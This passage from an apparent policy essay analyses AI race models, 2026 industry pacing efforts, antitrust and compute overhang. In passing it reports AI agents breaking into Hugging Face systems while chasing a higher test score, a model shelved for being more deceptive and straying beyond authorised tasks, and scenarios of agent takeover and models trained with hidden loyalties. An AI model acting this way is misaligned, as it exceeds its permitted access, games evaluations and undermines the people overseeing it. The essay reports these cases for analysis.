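| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies race | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies race | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

If the prize did not depend on speed, three companies acting separately would take 55 months and run a 12 per cent risk. Removing the contest in this way closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule. It would close only 39 per cent of the original gap if companies already had to count all the hazard they cause. The effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

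Restraint by one company helps much less than a common rule. If one of three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls only to 57 per cent. Companies also partly offset higher safety spending by racing harder. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent.

Open publication does much better in the model. If every company published its capabilities findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead and win a prize by hurrying. Each company's research would also speed up everyone's arrival and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so each company would weigh the full hazard. The hurdle would fall to 0.25 per cent, and the companies would slow down as much as under a common rule.

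In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, which partly restores the race. Foreign rivals can also read what the companies publish. Gan counts only the danger of misaligned AI, so the result leaves out what criminals might do with the published research.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that three racing companies would put half their compute into capability research and chose *κ* to match, so the model is not evidence that three companies would race this hard. It does estimate how the race would change under a common rule or with a different number of companies.

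The race model assumes a 55 per cent share for capability and safety research together. This can be roughly checked against a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which finds from one frontier company's 2026 accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending was not for serving paying customers. The model's assumption therefore does not obviously exaggerate the race.

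The effect is smaller but persists under a less pessimistic starting assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the hurdle for three racing companies is 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule cuts the risk from 25 to about 4 per cent.

The claim that companies race harder when there are more of them is less secure. Gan treats the industry's hazard as an average, so each company becomes less dangerous whenever another joins. Gan also tries a version in which every company carries its own fixed hazard, which seems more realistic if each frontier model is a separate danger. The hurdles are then 7.5, 8.3 and 8.0 per cent for two, three and four companies, so a fourth company makes the others race slightly less. Total risk still rises with each added company in all the cases Gan calculated, up to five companies, because there are more sources of danger.

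The model also cannot be fitted to very short takeoffs, because no value of *κ* leads companies to settle on 50 per cent research if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. The same danger is concentrated in fewer months, so rushing avoids more exposure to it, and beyond a certain speed the value of waiting falls. Takeoffs this short are quite plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period run from 9 to 18 months. When Gan keeps *κ* at 0.075 instead of refitting it, companies race at the maximum 95 per cent if takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, and at 33 per cent if it lasts 36. So if short timelines bring fast takeoffs, as Cotra suspects, they could make each company race harder even with the same number of rivals.

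### When two firms can hold back

The companies in Gan's model pick one research share and keep it, so they cannot respond when a rival slows down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety improves at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Racing means always going at top speed, and pacing means going slowly enough for safety to keep up.

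The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of the danger the firms would face if they raced from the point where safety has caught up:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

In one example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that are level would both do better by pacing. But if the rival is certain to keep racing, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its current profit by racing immediately, and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The firms can therefore stay in a race that neither wants, even though slowing down alone would cost the leader less than 2 per cent of what it earns by racing.

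If timelines shorten because AI capabilities advance faster while safety research does not, *g* falls and both cutoffs rise, so the danger has to be greater before firms will hold back. A shorter timeline could therefore make the same two firms harder to restrain. It would help only if it also sped up safety research or convinced the firms that the danger was higher than they had thought.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, the rival can build a lead before anyone reacts. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing lasts only if the delay between progress and deployment is short enough.

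How quickly developers can see each other stop may matter more than how many developers there are. Fudenberg and Koh showed in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that if firms can see immediately when a rival stops for good, they will all stop by a definite point, and the argument extends to more than two firms. When news travels slowly, two firms may never stop, and disaster is then certain. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot reward a rival's caution later. Even when firms can respond, faster news is not always better, because it can tempt firms that only partly trust each other to wait for the other to stop first.

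### What people did in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race, using 172 pairs of participants. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

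Whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent made no significant difference to how careful people were, although the researchers had predicted, before collecting the data, that a higher maximum would make them more careful. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

The researchers then looked for other explanations across 2,888 decisions. The most robust predictor was a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round, which raised the odds of an unsafe choice by a factor of about 1.9. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other variables the analysis included. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

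These later findings are exploratory, so another experiment should test them. The setback hit only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe would hit everyone. Every race had two players, so the experiment cannot show whether three or five would behave worse. It does show that people often take risks with a single rival, and that one player's risk-taking can provoke the other's.

### How few is few enough?

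In the main version of Gan's model, most of the benefit of a smaller field comes from going from two companies to one. Going from four companies to three lowers the chance of catastrophe from 81 to 75 per cent, and going from three to two lowers it to 53 per cent. A single company has no rivals, so the hurdle drops to 0.25 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to about 6 per cent. The field now has about five American companies and several Chinese ones, and it is very unlikely to shrink to one because advanced AI arrives in 2027 instead of 2030.

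A single developer would create a different danger, because whoever controlled it might use it to seize power. In one estimate, Forethought puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22 per cent on the 2027 timeline and 7 per cent on the 2045 timeline.

Having only two or three companies would therefore not be enough to stop a race. A small number of companies would help much more if it made a common rule easier to agree on and enforce, because in Gan's model such a rule slows three companies as much as removing two of them would.

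## Is it easier to get restraint when a few people decide?

In Gan's model, a common rule slows the race far more than one company's restraint does, so it matters who would have to agree to such a rule. Advocates of short timelines point out that today a few chief executives and a few officials in Washington could set limits on the most advanced models. Many of them have said publicly that the risk is real, and safety researchers inside the companies can talk to them. If advanced AI arrived decades later, the people in charge might be more numerous, less worried, or in countries where today's safety researchers know nobody.

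Suppose a limit needs the agreement of all *n* leaders, and each independently accepts it with probability *q*. The chance that they all agree is *q*^*n*. If *q* is 0.9, three leaders all agree 73 per cent of the time, and twenty leaders only 12 per cent. But the leaders' willingness matters as much as their number. Three leaders with *q* at 0.7 all agree 34 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for six leaders with *q* at 0.9. So the argument depends on today's leaders being willing to accept limits, as well as on there being few of them.

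### From the July letter to the November delay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

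The letter was not binding. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted mechanisms for a possible later slowdown and did not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it on those terms. Vague wording also accounted for some of the agreement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could cover anything from today's security breaches to human extinction. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, thinks its drafters chose the ambiguous phrase so that more people could sign.

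OpenAI had already slowed down by then, for a different reason. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

**The September essay.** On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown. Two things had changed his mind over the summer: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he feared that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

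1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. That step does not slow anything, though Amodei considers it the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. OpenAI made the same commitment, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

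Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay within an hour, Altman 90 minutes after that, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, the same evening. Advocates of a small field would hope for this kind of quick response. The leaders plainly did not decide independently of one another, contrary to the simple formula's assumption, and one rival's endorsement may have made the next one easier.

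But two other people whose cooperation would matter refused. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said each company should make its own technology safe and already had good reason to, since it would be liable for harm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies chips to most of the leading developers, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Even the leaders who want outside rules had proposed different ones that summer. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compares Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body with Amodei's call for mandatory testing and tighter control of chips.

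These executives are also limited in what they can agree among themselves. Amodei writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Released Chinese models are now about level with American ones, so there is little room for a slowdown without Beijing's agreement, unless the American companies' unreleased models are well ahead. The few people who would have to agree therefore include some whom American safety researchers can hardly reach even today.

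**The White House Accord.** On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of controls:

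- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The signatories said nothing about how fast anyone should develop AI, which probably explains how Zuckerberg and Huang could sign two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They wrote that it might make sense to turn the controls into law over time.

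Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. A company that drops its outside auditor risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled.

The day before the signing, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company and had signed the July letter, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. No regulator or agreement required the decision. OpenAI applied its own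 standards, which it can change. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, the episode supports one part of the case for short timelines, because it suggests that safety staff inside a leading company can sometimes stop a launch.

**Anthropic's delay.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the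 company would extend it if necessary.

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but the AI Futures Project expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic could end the delay or the waiting period at any time, because neither is formalised yet, though Amodei hopes to formalise them over time.

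| 2026 | Who acted | Did it slow anything? | What was binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Employees of several companies | No | Nothing |
| September essay | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No | Company promises to admit evaluators |
| White House Accord | Six companies and the president | No | Promises of controls, with no legal force |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Yes, one release | OpenAI's own standards |
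| Training delay | Anthropic | Yes, one training run | Nothing beyond Anthropic's own decision |

Each company that slowed something down did so alone, and what the companies signed together contained no limit on speed. The lack of a joint limit matters a great deal because one company's restraint achieves so little in Gan's model. The small field made it easy for leaders to announce that they agreed, but they did not reach a common rule in the four months after the letter, which is a long time if the forecasts for 2027 are right.

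### Are today's leaders unusually cautious?

Sacrifices are better evidence of caution than endorsements, and several leaders made them. Anthropic gave up six weeks, OpenAI gave up a launch, and Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Sloan (2026) quotes this in *Pacing consensus* as a sign of how far opinion had moved among industry leaders.

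Other evidence about the same companies points the other way. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report came out during an event where Altman was presenting more autonomous products.

The letter also has less support among staff than its famous signers suggest. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed it, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These shares rely on LinkedIn's figures for each company's size, and many employees may never have seen the letter, but the gap between the companies is still large. The letter had no signers from xAI, although Musk later endorsed Amodei's essay.

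Anthropic's record has drawn the most criticism because the company presents itself as the careful one. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

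Amodei gives Anthropic's side in the November essay. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because rivals want to match them, and rejects the idea that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

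Amodei describes a way for responsible practices to spread that seems to depend on there being few companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This should work best when a few companies compete for the same researchers, and would probably work less well with fifty companies in ten countries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts the trade-off is worthwhile. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so rivals that copy them while speeding up to compete could leave everyone worse off.

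I find the February decision harder to defend than the rest of the record. Anthropic slowed down in November, so it could still pause without the commitments. But a commitment with stated conditions lets rivals and the public know in advance when a company will stop. A promise to stop if its leaders change their minds leaves that decision to people who lose money by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this matters to competitors because a firm holds back more readily when it can count on its rival to do the same.

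Calling the current leaders "unusually cautious" also means comparing them with whoever would lead later, and we can't interview those people. The closest available comparison is with Meta and SpaceX, which caught up with the frontier in August. Zuckerberg, at Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown, while Musk, at SpaceX, supported one. Meta's leadership was divided, since its chief scientist and its director of alignment and risk had both signed the July letter. Two companies are too few to show that newcomers are less cautious.

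Later leaders might also be more cautious. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". Both became more careful after watching capable models misbehave, and a leader in 2035 may have watched much worse. Zuckerberg and Huang saw the same incidents and drew a different conclusion, so temperament and business interests matter too.

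Over the next few years, the officials may change more than the executives. If AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, Trump will be in office, and his current policy is that companies should police themselves. By the end of 2030 the United States will have a different president, who may or may not be more willing to impose restraint. But people who favour early automation because today's decision-makers are receptive have to count this administration among those decision-makers.

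### Competition law

The risk of being sued may be one reason the companies have not agreed on a speed. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action that four consumers filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) identifies paying subscribers as the people who might have lost out. The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss).

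The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said that its cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

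Whatever the court decides, the lawsuit gives companies a reason not to announce that they are slowing down. Companies hold back more easily when each can see what the others are doing, and the simplest way to show it is to announce it, but in this case the announcements became evidence. A careful lawyer might now advise an executive to slow down without telling anyone, which would protect the company but give its rivals no reason to follow.

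The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sorts cooperation into types, from testing each other's models and sharing accident reports to pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already has an information-sharing arrangement, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran a trial joint evaluation of alignment. An agreed pause is riskier because it resembles the limits on output that cartels use to raise prices. Felstead adds that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies even from cooperation that would be legal.

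In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that several existing legal routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight, leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. These routes help with tests and standards, but it is less clear that they would cover a deal to train models more slowly.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption anyway, one that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration means that it suspects them of trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned their sincerity because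 they were asking for more regulation and for protection from competition law at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

The suspicion is reasonable. A few companies can enforce an agreement to slow down, just as they can enforce one to fix prices, because each can watch the others and nobody outside the group can take their customers. A pact that protects the public from dangerous AI could also protect its members from competition, and an outsider would have trouble telling the two apart. Sacks made a similar point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not break it, which may partly explain why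 the only real delays of 2026 came from companies acting alone.

A government could remove most of the legal problem by imposing the limit itself, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. The plaintiffs rely on the absence of any such order. But a short timeline leaves little time to impose one, and a class action can easily last longer than the months that some forecasters expect to remain, so the companies would have to decide whether to cooperate before any court had ruled on what was allowed.

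### The danger of few people in charge

Restraint is easier to agree on when few people decide, because each of them has a veto. But a small group can also conspire more easily, and abuse of power is more dangerous because fewer people can stop it. Suppose, using an invented number, that each person who learns of an illegitimate plan would expose or block it with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If three people know, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If twenty know, it is more than 99.9 per cent.

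Davidson and colleagues set out the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed many helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI that does their work would remove that obstacle. A head of government could replace people with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside a company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army or the civil service later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who might resist.

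Short of a coup, a company's leaders could use exclusive access to advanced AI to keep a lead that nobody can challenge, or a government could use it to avoid losing elections. The people involved might sincerely believe they were preventing a disaster. If a leader thinks a rival's AI could kill everyone, almost any step to stay ahead can look justified.

A short timeline makes all this more likely. Few companies would have the technology when it first becomes powerful enough to matter, and their leaders would not yet face much outside control. Illinois's audits, for example, would probably start too late. Governments would also have had little time to write rules on who may give orders to AI systems in an army or a ministry, or to learn how to check a model for hidden loyalties. Forethought roughly estimates that a coup in a dominant United States is more likely on an early timeline than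 on a late one.

Employees are another check that could weaken early. More than a thousand of them signed the July letter, and their employers had reason to listen because they still needed staff to build and test their models. Once AI can do the research, a company that loses half its staff over a chief executive's reckless decision may slow down very little. This would happen on any timeline, but a longer one gives legislatures and courts more time to establish another check.

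A fast takeoff would add to the danger, since a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up. With a slow takeoff, rivals and governments would have time to respond even if AI arrived early. Power could still become concentrated on a long timeline, since rising costs or a dominant government project could leave only a few developers.

Ordinary mistakes are more likely than coups, and they are harder to correct when power is concentrated. The OpenAI executives who reportedly dismissed safety warnings did not need anyone else's permission. If OpenAI had been the only frontier company, no rival could have shown that a more careful approach was possible, and customers could not have switched to a competitor. A monopoly would also rule out Musk's proposal to give competitors a week or two to examine each new model before its release. He argues that competitors understand the technology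 and have an incentive to keep each other honest.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, objected to the September plans on similar grounds. He welcomed deliberate pacing but wrote that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needs broad representation across companies, countries and fields. If all those representatives had a veto, agreement would become much less likely, as the arithmetic for twenty leaders shows. They could instead have the right to see what is happening and report it. Embedded evaluators have close to this role. They can raise an alarm but can't block a decision, so adding them would make abuses easier to expose without making limits harder to agree on. So far, however, they have access only because the companies choose to give it.

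## Does an earlier arrival leave less spare computing power for a sudden jump?

Altman's case for short timelines relies on an early arrival leaving less of a compute overhang, so that AI improves gradually instead of jumping. The World Wide Web made this kind of jump. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how quickly it went from an obscure technical standard to a household name. It spread so fast because offices and homes already had computers, many with modems. In the same way, a new AI method could run immediately on millions of chips that people had bought for something else.

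### Three meanings of overhang

Altman did not define the term, and people use it for at least three things.

One definition of overhang is compute that exists but that nobody yet uses for AI. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it similarly, as how far the leading companies could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by training on more chips. By that measure, an early arrival can leave more overhang. When Altman's post came out, one reader objected that companies could still increase their use of compute enormously over the next few years, so AI that arrived very soon would arrive with most of that scaling still to do.

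Invented figures show how both sides can be right. Suppose a company builds the decisive AI in 2027 with 1 million chips, when the world has 20 million. It could still grow twentyfold by acquiring the rest. Suppose instead that the AI arrives in 2037, when the world has a billion chips and the leading company already runs 400 million of them. If the AI needs all 400 million, the company can grow only 2.5-fold, so the later arrival leaves less room for a jump. But if AI came late only because everyone was missing an idea, and it needs just 1 million chips, the company can run 400 copies on the day it has the idea. Altman's claim fits a world where ideas are scarce and chips pile up, but not one where progress comes from steadily using more chips.

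Overhang can also mean the room to improve algorithms so that they get more out of the compute already in use. The first AI able to automate research will probably waste a lot of computing power, and it could find ways to do the same work with less. If chips are scarce when it arrives, its designers must already have made it fairly efficient, which leaves less to gain. But a company can also build such an AI early by spending heavily on a wasteful method, which leaves more room for improvement.

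The remaining meaning of "spare computing power" is compute that accumulates during a pause, when AI research stops but chip production continues. An early arrival avoids this buildup only if the alternative is a pause that later ends. Ten years of steady work and a ten-year ban followed by rapid development can both produce AI in the same year, but only the ban leaves a stockpile of compute.

### How a pause shortens the takeoff

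Gan's model shows how large an effect such a stockpile could have. In the model, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, compute doubles every six months, and research capacity doubles every twelve. Suppose every company stops capability research for the first 12 months while chip production continues as before.

1. Count research in months of work at the capacity companies have when takeoff begins. Without a pause, capacity keeps growing, so 18 months deliver (12/ln 2) × (2^1.5 − 1), or about 31.7 months' worth.
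2. The companies need the same 31.7 months' worth after a pause. Better AI makes research up to ten times as productive along the way, but that boost depends on how capable the AI is and not on the date.
3. Research capacity doubles during the pause, so the companies need only 15.8 months' worth at their new capacity.
4. They finish after *T* months, where (12/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 15.8. This gives *T* ≈ 11.2.

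The final AI therefore arrives after 23.2 months instead of 18, so a year's pause delays it by only 5.2 months and shortens the takeoff by more than a third. The second half of the rise in capability, to which Gan assigns three quarters of the danger, takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

The pause still helps in this model because safety research continues through it. With Gan's hazard figures, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent without a pause to about 52 per cent with one. If chip growth also stops during the pause, the chance falls to 40 per cent, a figure Gan used to calibrate the model. The stockpile cancels about a third of the benefit. The model assumes that a month of safety research is as useful before takeoff as near its end, which favours an early pause.

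The outcome depends heavily on what happens to chips, as the same formula shows for other cases.

| Capability research | Compute | Length of takeoff | Delay to the final AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Doubles every 6 months | 18.0 months | None |
| 12-month pause | Doubles every 6 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 12-month pause | Doubles every 12 months during the pause, then every 6 | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
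| 12-month pause | Stops growing during the pause | 18.0 months | 12 months |
| 24-month pause | Doubles every 6 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| No pause | Stops growing for the whole takeoff | 31.7 months | 13.7 months |

In the last row, a complete halt to chip growth delays the final AI by more than a one-year pause does. It also lengthens the takeoff, which an ordinary pause shortens. Such a halt is unrealistic, but the result gives anyone who worries about overhang a reason to favour limits on chips over limits on research alone.

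Compute matters even more in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of that length. The same slowdown would lengthen Gan's takeoff only from 18 to 22.5 months. Much of the difference arises because the 2025 model assumes that AI can't keep accelerating through software alone.

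Limits on chips could backfire, though. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* argues that companies now focus mostly on using more compute and neglect efficiency gains that are harder to find. If a limit made them look for those gains, and some of the new methods also worked at large scale, AI could end up more capable once the limit was lifted.

### Slowing down without a stockpile

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only a few days, because research continues in the meantime. A waiting period before the company uses each new model for research gains more time, because it slows the loop in which AI improves AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and AI that automates nearly all white-collar work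 by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving chips to other work instead of leaving them idle. In its example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Auditors would check how each company uses its chips. But if the cap ended, a company could move the chips back to research very quickly, so the overhang would still exist even though every chip was busy.

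The main thing to avoid is a sudden end to a restriction on training. AI Impacts points out that such a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and progress can then largely catch up. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof recommends caps that rise over time at an adjustable rate. Nobody knows exactly when the critical period will begin, and a pause that ends before then may add no time to that period or even shorten it.

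### Have stockpiles caused jumps before?

The examples from other technologies are surprisingly weak. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, AI Impacts researcher Heninger (2023) looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external stopped a technology, its inputs kept improving, and progress then raced back towards the old trend. The search drew on 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies.

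The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose sharply over the next two years but did not quite reach the old trend, and then another lull followed. Few people had put serious money into the record, so the jump may be weak evidence about an industry as valuable as AI.

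Progress in optical cables paused and then fully recovered, but the cause was internal, as the next generation of cable needed three design changes at once. The end of Prohibition in the United States might also have produced a jump, since industrial methods had improved greatly during the thirteen-year ban. Heninger found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

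In the comments on Heninger's post, a reader proposed warships as a possible example of overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the building of battleships, and the American fleet grew enormously after the treaty lapsed in 1936. By the reader's count, the number of American aircraft carriers, weighted for size, grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found a pattern like overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers, and the tonnage figures were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. Another commenter gave the obvious alternative explanation, that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war.

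Heninger suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and a ban drives away investors and skilled workers, who may not return. A ban also reduces demand for the banned technology's inputs. AI companies buy a large share of the world's most advanced chips, so a ban on AI would slow the improvement of those chips.

This evidence counts only slightly against treating a jump as the default. Outside forces have rarely stopped an important technology, so there were few chances to see a recovery. Heninger's explanations also fit a long ban better than the slowdowns people now propose. A company that stopped capability research for a year but kept selling its existing models would still have revenue, staff and a reason to buy chips. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, it would serve more customers than before. The 5.2-month figure is most plausible under these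 conditions.

### Why an early arrival may bring a faster takeoff

Forethought gives two reasons to expect short timelines and fast takeoffs to come together, the opposite of what Altman hoped.

The first is that AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip production, and these feedback loops run at different speeds. A new training method can be used as soon as it works, but more chips require factories and power plants that take years to build. AI will probably automate the fast loops first, too. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, software will probably drive most of the takeoff. If that happens in 2045, the takeoff is more likely to depend on chip production.

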